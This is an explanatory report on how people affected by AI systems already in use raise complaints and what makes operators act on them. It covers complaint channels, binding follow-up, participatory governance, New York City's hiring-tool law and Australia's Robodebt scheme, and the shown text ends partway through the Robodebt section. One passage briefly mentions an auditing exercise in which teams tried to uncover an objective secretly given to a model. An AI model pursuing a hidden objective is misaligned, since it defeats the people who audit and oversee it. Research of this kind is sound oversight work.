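# Community review of AI systems after launch: how concerns are raised and what makes operators act on them

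## From complaint to change: what review after launch involves

Community review after launch is outsiders' scrutiny of an AI system already in use, usually because of something it has done to them or to people they speak for. Examples include a benefits claimant who disputes a fraud flag and a residents' group that wants its council to remove a set of cameras. Their concerns have to reach the *operator*, which is the city, agency, company or other body that runs the system and can change it or switch it off. Many operators buy their systems from a separate *developer*, so the operator may hear about a fault that only the developer can fix.

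Much of the formal testing of AI takes place before release, in controlled conditions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, point out that these tests cannot account for the conditions of real use, and that an AI system may respond differently to the same input at different times. Some faults therefore appear only once the system is in use, when the people who built or bought it are often no longer obliged to listen to complaints.

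### Who the community is

The most obvious members are users, who chose the system or at least know that they are using it. Other people never had a choice, such as job applicants ranked by an employer's software. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) calls them *decision subjects*, meaning people directly subject to decisions that an AI system makes or that someone makes with its help. Residents live alongside cameras and driverless cars whether or not they have any use for them, and a school may have to speak up for pupils who are in no position to complain. The term *affected people* covers all of these groups and anyone else whom a system's behaviour touches.

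Companies tend to hear from a narrow group of people. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. They found that companies consulted people mainly for commercial reasons, such as customer value and legal compliance. The study covers development, not the period after launch, but a complaints process built on the same priorities would easily miss people without an account.

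Organisations often take a concern further than one person can. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 real disputes. Individuals usually came forward after a direct loss. Public-interest groups stepped in where the harm affected many people or was hard to trace to a single decision, and unions and employee groups sometimes objected before any harm had occurred. The study used public sources, so its sample leans towards disputes that reached the courts or the press and mostly lacks complaints that were made privately and went no further.

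This differs from an operator's technical monitoring, which starts from what the operator has decided to measure. Rao and colleagues sort such monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still functions as intended, whether its infrastructure holds up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what its wider effects are. Complaints could in principle inform several of these, but a tool can be online, fast and stable by every measure on the operator's dashboard while still flagging the wrong people at a steady rate.

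A regulator's inspectors ask whether an operator has met its legal duties. They may be able to demand documents or impose fines, powers that complainants lack. However, Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* (2026) explains that Britain's online safety regulator cannot investigate or act on an individual's complaint about an online service, although it can use such complaints to follow emerging trends. Regulators can also struggle to enforce fines abroad. Several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, but Pi and colleagues report that it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it falls outside European jurisdiction.

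### The steps, with an invented example

Suppose a public agency uses a screening tool to check 200,000 benefit claimants a year for possible fraud, and the tool wrongly flags 1% of them, or 2,000 people. The agency suspends their payments.

Somebody first has to notice the problem. A claimant can see that the money has stopped, but the letter may not mention software, and a single wrong flag looks much like a clerical error. The same difficulty arises in real disputes. In a lawsuit over the applicant-screening tools of Workday, a US software company, the alleged discrimination was spread across thousands of job seekers and many employers. Pi and colleagues cite that scattering of responsibility as one reason the case remains unresolved.

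The report then has to reach the operator through a *complaint channel*, which is any set route by which affected people can report a problem with a running system. The channel's design influences what people report. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes feedback menus that always offered categories for poor output but only sometimes for harm, bias or offensive content. Some products put a "Report" button outside the ordinary feedback form, in a place where users might not think to look.

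In the invented agency, 5% of the wrongly flagged people complain, which makes 100 complaints. That rate may be too high. KFF, a US health policy organisation, reports in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) that insurers on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. Patients appealed about 263,000 of those denials, or about 0.3%. At that rate, the agency would receive six complaints. The comparison is loose because many of the denials were presumably correct and the figures do not separate out decisions made with AI. Some patients probably also didn't appeal because they didn't know they could. In a 2023 KFF survey, 51% of consumers were unsure whether they could take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

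The agency writes back to all 100 to confirm that it has their complaints. This is *acknowledgement*, confirmation that the operator has received or understood a concern, with no commitment to act. Some complainants do not get even that. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) draws on interviews with users of AI companions, which are chatbots built for friendship or romance. One user described a lead developer who answered complaints on a forum by suggesting that users had caused the behaviour they were complaining about. The same user also said that technical failures had blocked access to the reporting channels. This is one user's account, but it shows how an operator can have channels for complaints and still not address them.

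Suppose the agency restores the payments of all 100 people. Each has then received an *individual remedy*, meaning the operator has corrected one person's case without changing the system. The restored payments may be what covers a claimant's rent. But the other 1,900 cases remain uncorrected, and the tool will wrongly flag about 2,000 more people next year. After five years at this rate, the agency will have corrected 500 cases and left 9,500 uncorrected, while its records will show that it resolved every complaint.

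Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to Pi and colleagues, the state granted back pay but resisted auditing or withdrawing the algorithm, and abandoned it only after lawsuits and public outcry. In the cases they studied, operators often made exceptions for the people who sued while defending the system itself.

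To get beyond single cases, someone has to put similar reports together. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that one bad experience does not by itself reveal a fault in the system, but several similar ones may. If the invented agency has 20 local offices, each receives about five complaints a year and has little reason to connect them. In a single file, the same 100 complaints might turn out to come largely from people with irregular wages. The count would still understate the problem, because 100 complaints among 200,000 claimants suggest an error rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. Statistical methods for combining reports therefore have to allow for everyone who did not complain.

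Somebody also has to be responsible for the file. Dai and colleagues note that this could be the operator, an organisation that uses the system (such as a hospital) or an outside body such as a charity. They knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

A pattern in recorded complaints does not lead to change until someone with authority decides what to do about it. Clerks who can reopen a claim usually cannot alter the tool, and the engineers responsible for altering it may never see the claims. At one of the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues, a participant said it was unclear what the plan was "for when an anomaly is detected".

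Complaints and fixed dates are the two main triggers for a decision. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a proposal for AI in public space, would give residents four routes for complaints: they could ask for a correction to public information about a system, contest a particular output, object to a use beyond the agreed scope and request a pause, or, where harms are systematic, trigger an audit or a review of whether to decommission the system. A *periodic review* is a scheduled examination of a running system that ends in a decision to continue, modify or stop it, regardless of how many people have complained.

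If the decision goes the complainants' way, the operator makes a *system change*: it alters, restricts or withdraws the system so that the same fault stops for everyone. Even if the invented agency only halved the tool's errors, it would spare 1,000 people a year, ten times as many as its complaints desk helped, and most of them would never have complained. But this would not compensate anyone the tool had already flagged. System change can happen without individual remedy, and vice versa. Pi and colleagues record that Character.AI, a chatbot company facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the individual suits had ended.

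Change can come quickly when conditions are favourable. Four disputes in the sample of Pi and colleagues ended within the year they began. In all four, the harm was immediate, its source was plain, and the institution had a cheap alternative available. In one of them, the UK government in 2020 withdrew the algorithm that had set A-level grades, the school-leaving results on which university places depend, and students got corrected grades. Conditions are much less favourable for changing a benefits tool that saves an agency staff time and whose errors affect scattered individuals.

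The last step is *verification*, a check after a fix that the reported behaviour has stopped. The agency could run the 100 disputed cases through the altered tool, but that would be a weak test on its own, because a patch can fix those cases and miss the rest. Having a caseworker examine each flag in a random sample of new ones would be a stronger test.

### Three meanings of "binding"

A complaint procedure has *binding follow-up* when raising a concern creates an enforceable duty to investigate, decide or act. The term therefore covers anything from a promise to reply by letter to an order to switch a system off.

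The lightest form of review is a duty to reply. Since January 2026, organisations that represent users or the public have been able to bring a "super-complaint" to Ofcom about features or conduct of online services that risk significant harm. Ofcom tells the organisation within 30 days whether it is eligible, and usually responds to an admissible complaint within 90. These deadlines guarantee an answer, which is more than most complainants get, but Ofcom may answer that it will take no action.

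A duty to decide goes further, since somebody must rule on the matter, but its effect depends on what they must rule on. The 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets requirements for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, which includes decisions about eligibility for benefits. People affected by such a decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". A successful appeal settles one claimant's case, but the tool stays in use. For concerns about the tool itself, agencies must give the public a way to submit feedback where appropriate and must use it to inform their decisions, but they do not have to decide any particular question by any particular date.

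The strongest obligation is a duty to change the system. The same OMB memorandum requires an agency to safely discontinue a high-impact use of AI that does not meet the minimum practices, which include testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and the appeals just described. This duty depends on whether the agency follows the practices, not on whether people complain, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after a written assessment of the risks. An agency that followed every practice would still have to apply "appropriate mitigations" to problems its monitoring uncovered, but it would largely judge for itself what was appropriate.

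Courts can order an operator to change a system, though even that may not be enough. In Idaho, people with disabilities challenged the formula that set their Medicaid budgets, arguing that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest cuts. In 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. Pi and colleagues found in 2026 that the replacement was still incomplete, and concluded that campaigners should treat enforcing a promised change as a separate stage.

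Cases differ widely in how far concerns get along this route and in what obliges anyone to move them forward. The cases considered here are New York City's hiring law, Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme, Meta's Oversight Board, ChatGPT, Waymo's driverless cars around Austin's school buses, San Diego's licence-plate readers, and the complaint rights in European Union and Californian law.

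## Why oversight often ends when a system goes live

Most efforts to give the public a say in AI take place during design, and few continue after it. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers that described using participatory methods to design an AI system. They searched a large archive of computing research and the proceedings of leading AI conferences, and excluded papers that only called for participation or criticised it. They coded each project by why it involved people, who those people were, how they took part and what they could influence.

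| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants influence the user interface | 80 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Let participants influence the model, for example its inputs or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Involved participants in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Kept community members involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Let participants rule out using AI | 0 |

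One of the 12 researchers and practitioners whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". The projects in the study were advertised as participatory, so ordinary development probably involves less participation. Many research projects never become a running service, so the figure of three doesn't measure how often operators shut people out after launch. It does show that the relationships later oversight could depend on seldom exist by the time a system is ready.

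Commercial practice looks similar. Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 practitioners and read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders to shift decision-making power, and 15 recommended it to enable public scrutiny, including monitoring after launch. Among the practitioners, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Expecting a system to affect a group made no statistically significant difference to whether practitioners involved that group. The sample was mostly male and based in the UK, and it probably leaned towards people interested in the subject, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

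What happens after release is also poorly documented. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, and found no settled standards for what to measure once a system is running. AI incident databases each use their own criteria, and workshop participants complained that incident monitoring relies heavily on news coverage. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know how people are using it unless the organisations that run products on it tell them. The report collects expert opinion and does not count how many operators monitor their systems, but it suggests that operators often have no record of a system's effects to share, even if they want to.

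### How oversight lapses

AI systems tend to need approval only once, before launch. At that stage, a sceptical reviewer has leverage because the system cannot go live until somebody signs it off. Afterwards, it keeps running unless somebody decides to stop it. Third-party evaluations are also "often one-off events", according to one participant in workshops run by Rao and colleagues, and experts have not agreed on what should trigger a new one. A yearly vote on whether to continue, such as the one San Diego holds on its licence-plate readers, makes the operator seek approval again.

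Funding tends to run out at about the time a system goes live. If a contract pays for the delivery of a working tool, someone has to commission any later change as new work. Monitoring can also be an optional extra. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that developers have no incentive to build it unless customers will pay for it. Academic researchers told Delgado and colleagues that they had to fit relationships with communities into single semesters, or start multi-year projects hoping to get a grant. When the funding stops, the people who knew whom to contact move on to other work.

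Meanwhile the system changes. Suppose that claimants' groups accept a benefits agency's fraud-screening tool because it uses only income records, and a year later the developer adds data on changes of address. The groups' approval did not cover that version. Even the vendors' customers who took part in the workshops described struggling to check new features before release. Residents consulted two years earlier are unlikely to hear about an update at all.

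People's opinions change as well. An interviewee in the study by Delgado and colleagues had asked people to compare options for allocating resources, to train a model on their preferences. Some first favoured whatever was near them, then started to wonder about poverty and income elsewhere. By the end, many had quite different priorities. A model trained on their early answers would have represented views they no longer held.

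Many affected people cannot object because they do not know a system is in use. Sometimes the organisation using it does not know either. Rao and colleagues heard about employees using AI services through personal accounts, and about AI features built into ordinary commercial products. An employer or agency that has no list of its AI systems cannot tell people which ones affect them.

Even people who know about a system and suspect a fault usually cannot prove or correct it, because only the operator, or a developer behind it, has the records and can change the system. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover an objective that a model had secretly been given. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Those teams were skilled and could study the model directly, whereas a residents' group usually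 has only the outputs its members happen to have seen. When developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, outsiders can inspect the model freely, but nobody can recall every copy.

### Consultation and authority

Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", written about urban planning in the United States, still gives the clearest vocabulary for what is missing here. The bottom two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, only look like participation. Arnstein called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because citizens may hear and be heard but have no assurance that officials will act on what they say. On the sixth rung, partnership, citizens negotiate with officials and share decisions. On the seventh, delegated power, they have the main say over a particular plan or programme, and on the eighth, citizen control,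 they run it.

On this scale, a complaint form is consultation at best. If the operator needed a residents' panel's consent before changing a model, the panel would hold delegated power over changes, even if it had no say over the budget. *To be truly participative*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site by a researcher working on projects in Malawi and the Philippines, places most participatory AI at informing and consultation. It also warns that consulting a community can be used to justify launching a system over which the community then has no authority.

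The ladder measures who makes a decision, not how good the decision is. Change is possible even on a low rung, since a complaint may persuade the operator, but the operator remains free to ignore the next one. Delgado and colleagues, who built a similar scale running from consulting people to letting them own the process, ask designers to specify in advance how much authority participants will have, without claiming that ownership is right for every project. That seems a fair minimum after launch too, when people who complain often do not know whether the person reading their complaint can change anything.

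### Why operators limit outside review

Operators have serious reasons for keeping decisions to themselves. If a driverless car misreads a road sign or a chatbot starts giving dangerous advice, the operator should fix it that day. Requiring a committee's consent for every model change would leave people exposed to a known fault until the committee could meet. Live systems also produce far more decisions than any panel could read. These reasons are much weaker for slower decisions, such as whether to renew a contract or extend a tool to a new group of people, where a month's delay rarely endangers anyone.

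Continued oversight also costs money. Tracking long-term effects requires extra records and long observation, and somebody has to establish the right answer in each case before anyone can count the errors. Rao and colleagues report that such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. A company that pays for this work may lose business to one that does not, and a public agency may have to take the money from the service it provides. Oversight also takes up participants' time. An interviewee in the study by Delgado and colleagues remarked that full participation would mean people coming to the office and making every decision, until "they don't have a life to live".

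Another interviewee said that community members could not discuss design choices until somebody had explained the consequences. This is a good reason to pay someone to explain them, but it does little to justify excluding people from questions about effects, which they often understand better than the engineers do. For example, a claimant can know that the agency has used the wrong month's wages without understanding machine learning.

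Security and privacy are harder problems to solve. If an agency published exactly which patterns trigger a fraud flag, people could use that information to avoid one. Conversation logs may contain medical or sexual details, and Rao and colleagues note that even the timestamps in an incident report might help someone identify a user. Companies may have no legal right to share such logs without consent. An operator can still publish totals or give vetted reviewers access under confidentiality rules, but then someone has to choose the reviewers and the public has to trust them.

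The objection I find hardest for advocates of community review is therefore not about secrecy.

The people who give feedback may not represent everyone a system affects. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that automated surveys tend to reach only "people who are unhappy", and project leads in the 80 papers often recruited whoever was easy to contact. An operator that adjusts a benefits tool to suit its best-organised critics could make the tool worse for claimants who never write in.

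Choosing a panel by lot, as citizens' assemblies do, reduces this risk, but the panel can easily miss the people a system harms most. If a tool wrongly flags 1% of claimants, about 60% of randomly chosen panels of 50 claimants will include none of them. A panel chosen by lot would therefore still need to hear from complainants.

Operators also don't always give their real reasons. Eight of the ten practitioners interviewed by Kallina and colleagues said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests, and seven mentioned conflicts with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about bad press. Ten interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they are a reason to ask an operator which particular decision would be too slow, costly or sensitive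 to share.

### Keeping authority with the community

*To be truly participative* proposes that communities keep authority over a system for as long as it runs. The model comes from Elinor Ostrom, an economist who won a Nobel prize for showing that communities can manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems themselves. In this model, the members of a *commons* decide who may use the resource and on what terms, watch for breaches and settle disputes.

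Applying this to AI means settling what the members share and who they are. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies such arrangements, listing data, model weights and an allocation of computing power among the resources members might share, and trusts, cooperatives and foundations among the legal forms. The choice of resource matters because control over one does not bring control over the others. A village that owns its recordings can refuse to supply more, but that alone will not stop a model already trained on the old ones. Misuse of data may also be harder to spot than a neighbour taking too much irrigation water, because it may leave no visible trace.

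Wikipedia is an older example of a community overseeing AI in use. *ORES* (2019) describes a system through which volunteers could help direct and audit machine-learning models running on the site, and presents this auditing as a form of community governance. Wikipedia was unusually well suited to this because its volunteers were already organised and did much of their work in public.

The Malawi Voice Data Commons is attempting something similar with far fewer advantages. It is meant to let rural people report emergencies by basic mobile phone in languages such as Chichewa, Chitumbuka and Chiyao. According to Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* (2026), local servers pick out urgent reports, and a version of OpenAI's Whisper speech-recognition model, adapted with new Chichewa recordings, improves the transcription. Committees led by traditional authorities meet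 monthly to review how the system is being used. They include women's and youth representatives, religious leaders and educators. Communities can ask at any time for their data to be deleted. *To be truly participative* goes further and describes councils that would oversee model updates and deployment decisions.

The more demanding speech analysis runs on a computing cluster at New York University, whose researchers lead the project. Portulans Institute says that by 2027 Malawian universities will own and operate the infrastructure and the government will pay the running costs, while communities keep control of governance. The committees would then depend on the universities and the government to carry out their decisions.

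In the Philippines, the same researchers are working with Kalinga State University on an Indigenous Knowledge Data Collaborative, which would let communities control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge. That control would cover data that might go into AI, but *To be truly participative* does not describe a running AI system that the communities could switch off.

In September 2025, the Malawi project won funding for a pilot from a joint venture of Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group. NYU Steinhardt's *Data Commons* puts the award at $100,000. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that Microsoft and The GovLab are now working with UNESCO on an incubator for Indigenous languages and cultures. These accounts give no full budget for the Malawi project, but *To be truly participative* says that travel, translation and payments to participants cost more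 than typical AI development budgets allow. Short-term funding remains the norm, but the paper argues that funders should treat these expenses as running costs, because a system whose governance funding ends after two years has failed even if the technology works.

There is little evidence of results. Portulans Institute states that the Malawi system cuts emergency response times from 72 hours to six, but it gives no data or method, and NYU Steinhardt describes the same system in the future tense, so the figure is better read as a goal. *To be truly participative* calls the projects early-stage experiments and acknowledges that gender, age and ethnicity affect who has influence in a community. None of these accounts reports an independent evaluation or describes a committee refusing a model update or ordering a pause, so it is still unknown whether the people running the servers would obey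 such an order.

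## New York City's hiring law: a complaint line that drew two complaints in two years

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers hiring software. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen people must have the tools checked for bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants that the tools are being used. The employer is the operator in this case, since it chooses the tool and can stop using it, and the developer is usually a software vendor. Complaints about breaches go to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which has received very few.

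### What employers must do

The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar statistical techniques to score, rank or make recommendations about job applicants or staff seeking promotion. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website.

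The auditor's main figure is the *impact ratio*, which is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool advances 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb.

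Employers must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use a tool and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. They can do this by email, in the job advert, or through a general statement on the careers page of their website. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

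### A yearly audit with no decision at the end

According to the city's guidance, the law does not require employers to take any specific action based on audit results. In another of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure, notify applicants and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Other anti-discrimination laws would still apply, but someone would have to bring a separate case under them.

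The yearly audit therefore falls short of a periodic review. The city can go to court to enforce the ban on using a tool without a current audit, even if the tool is fair, but this law gives it no power to stop the use of a tool because of bad audit results. A badly skewed tool is allowed under this law as long as its audit is current.

An automatic ban on tools that score below 0.8 would be crude. The "culture fit" example includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom score above the median. One more would have raised their ratio from 0.33 to 0.44. With numbers this small, chance alone could get a tool banned. A real review would therefore need someone to weigh the figures and hear the employer's explanation, but Local Law 144 doesn't assign anyone to do this.

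The published audits would also be a weak basis for such decisions. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. But 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and including those applicants could have raised or lowered many of the ratios. Some audits used invented test data, including applicant scores produced by a random number generator. Some employers and auditors also replaced each old audit with the new one, which made it harder to see whether a tool had improved.

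### Why enforcement came to depend on complaints

Employers post their audits on their own websites, and DCWP keeps no public register of them. To find an employer that is breaking the law, the agency must search for one or wait for a report.

DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and accounts differ on whether it had a choice. *Null Compliance* (2024), by researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, describes the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely used it. They write for DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out the bias audits the law requires and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. Still, the law's text doesn't mention complaints or make them a condition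 for a fine, and DCWP did review some companies on its own initiative.

Money and expertise were probably the bigger constraints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), DCWP's head at the time told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources to make up for this. Mayuga described an "education-first approach" and said the agency had not received a significant number of complaints.

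Relying on complaints makes sense for much of DCWP's other work. A delivery worker can see that a payment is short, and a hotel guest can see an unexpected fee on the bill, but a rejected job applicant usually sees only the rejection.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). DCWP received two complaints in those two years, according to RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In September 2024, more than a year into enforcement, the agency told Columbia News Service that it had still received none (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024).

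The auditors tested the complaint channel by calling 311, the city's general number for information and complaints, about automated hiring tools. RiskTemplate gives the results of the 12 calls:

| Where the call led | Calls |
|---|---|
| DCWP, the correct agency | 3 |
| The state Department of Labor | 8 |
| Back to the employer the caller was complaining about | 1 |

Staff did not log most of the auditors' twelve calls as complaints about hiring tools. Timko and Schmidt add that the agency's complaint records often omitted what the complaint was about and how it ended, so it is hard to tell whether either of the two real complaints achieved anything. Twelve calls are too few to give a precise failure rate, but the auditors knew which law they were asking about, and an ordinary applicant would probably have done worse.

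But misrouted calls can explain only a little of the shortage of complaints. If both complaints came by phone and three-quarters of such calls were misrouted, about eight people would have called in two years, in a city of more than eight million. Most people who could have complained must never have called.

The auditors also rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results. These violations are unproven, and one company may account for several. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help with technical questions.

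All 32 companies were on the list because researchers had already found their published audits. These employers had made some visible effort to comply, so the review could not provide information about employers that had published no audits.

### Why few complaints don't mean few problems

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But two complaints in two years would fit widespread violations as well as rare ones, because the applicants best placed to complain often don't know that anything is wrong.

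The city's guidance asks people who complain to include details of the job, the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know that there was a tool, let alone its name. Employers that neither publish an audit nor give notice are therefore the hardest to report. An alert applicant might spot a missing notice if the employer had published an audit. One critic of the law told Columbia News Service that job-seekers are "none the wiser", since they are rejected, hear nothing or move to the next round without learning why.

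A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will partly fix this. Employers there will have to give applicants the tool's trade name, the sources of its data and contact details (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*), which is much of what a New Yorker would need to complain. But Connecticut will not require bias audits, and employers that don't give the required notice will be as hard to detect as they are in New York.

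The complaint channel at the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) is also narrow. On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, the agency invites reports of a missing bias audit, a missing summary of results or a missing notice. It passes claims that a tool discriminated against someone to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Even many complaints to DCWP would mainly show which employers had failed to meet the audit and disclosure requirements, and would reveal little about whom the tools were rejecting.

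Employers can also conclude that the law doesn't apply to them. Under DCWP's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives the example of a company that uses AI to analyse applicants' voices and body language and says it weighs the result equally with a couple of other factors. That company is exempt, and applicants have no way to find out if its hiring managers in practice look mainly at the AI's result.

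*Null Compliance* provides the best evidence of how this works in practice. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined applicant might. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 12 (about 4%) had posted a notice.

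The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have emailed their notices to applicants, which the students would have missed because they did not apply for jobs. The sample also leaned towards employers of Cornell graduates. When the researchers wrote to the companies, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The study uses the term *null compliance* for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or is not covered by it.

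Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, with similar results. By November 2024 they had found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest US firms by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap is not a rate of violation either. But it is wide enough that the agency should have asked why it had received only two complaints.

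Some employers may have decided that it was safer not to publish their audits. A published audit showing a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may see a fine under Local Law 144 as the smaller risk. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Consumer Reports describes two changes that would make enforcement less dependent on applicants. The law could cover any tool that ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it, and could require employers to upload their audits to a central database. The database would at least show when an employer or vendor had stopped posting audits. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023, but only 13 were followed by a new report in 2024. Some of the other 12 employers or vendors may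 have withdrawn the tool or posted the new report somewhere hard to find, but with a database the agency could have written to all of them within a week.

### The agency's reply and what has changed since

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training and a way to track complaints from arrival to outcome. It also agreed to consult the city's technology office, ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year.

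The agency declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also would not agree to investigate all 17 possible violations that the auditors had identified, though it left open looking at some. It cited limited resources, which is a fair reason not to inspect every employer in the city but a much less convincing one for not following up a list the auditors had already compiled. The changes it accepted should help people who already know they have something to report, but will do little for everyone else.

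The agency has since become more aggressive in other areas. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, appointed Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, to run it. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a lawsuit over delivery workers' wages and a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms, backed by monthly reporting to help the agency spot violations quickly. The same methods could work for hiring tools, but Gibson Dunn lists the agency's priorities as hidden fees, subscriptions and workers' pay, and does not include Local Law 144.

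There is little sign that the agency has changed how it enforces the hiring law itself. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt were still warning employers about what could happen "if DCWP implements the audit's recommendations", and the agency's web page on the law still carried a note that enforcement "will begin" on July 5, 2023.

The city is also setting up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which must create a process for public complaints about the tools that city agencies use. The office was due by June 2026. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported in August that the budget included six posts for it but that City Hall had announced nothing further about the office's work. The office will cover only the city's own tools, so people rejected by a private employer's software will still have to complain to DCWP.

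## Australia's Robodebt: debts cancelled one by one while the scheme ran on

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that automatically calculated welfare debts and demanded repayment, mostly between 2015 and 2019. The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. It matters here because officials had to disclose more about how they dealt with complaints than operators of AI systems usually have to. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), questioned them and read their emails and legal advice.

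Robodebt drew a great many complaints, while New York's hiring law drew almost none. People who appealed against the calculation behind their debt usually won, but the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the scheme and Australia's Centrelink welfare offices, kept using that calculation.

### How income averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. *Income averaging* spread that total evenly across the fortnights. DHS then compared the averaged figure with what the person had reported and asked them to explain any difference (Kyrou 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*).

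Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then stop working and lawfully claim benefits in the second half. If the tax record covers the full year, averaging divides that income evenly across all 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

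The person truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the system finds A$13,000 of apparently hidden income. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. On the averaged figures, the person should have received only A$200 a fortnight, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total. DHS also charged a 10% "recovery fee", so the person is billed A$5,720 despite owing nothing.

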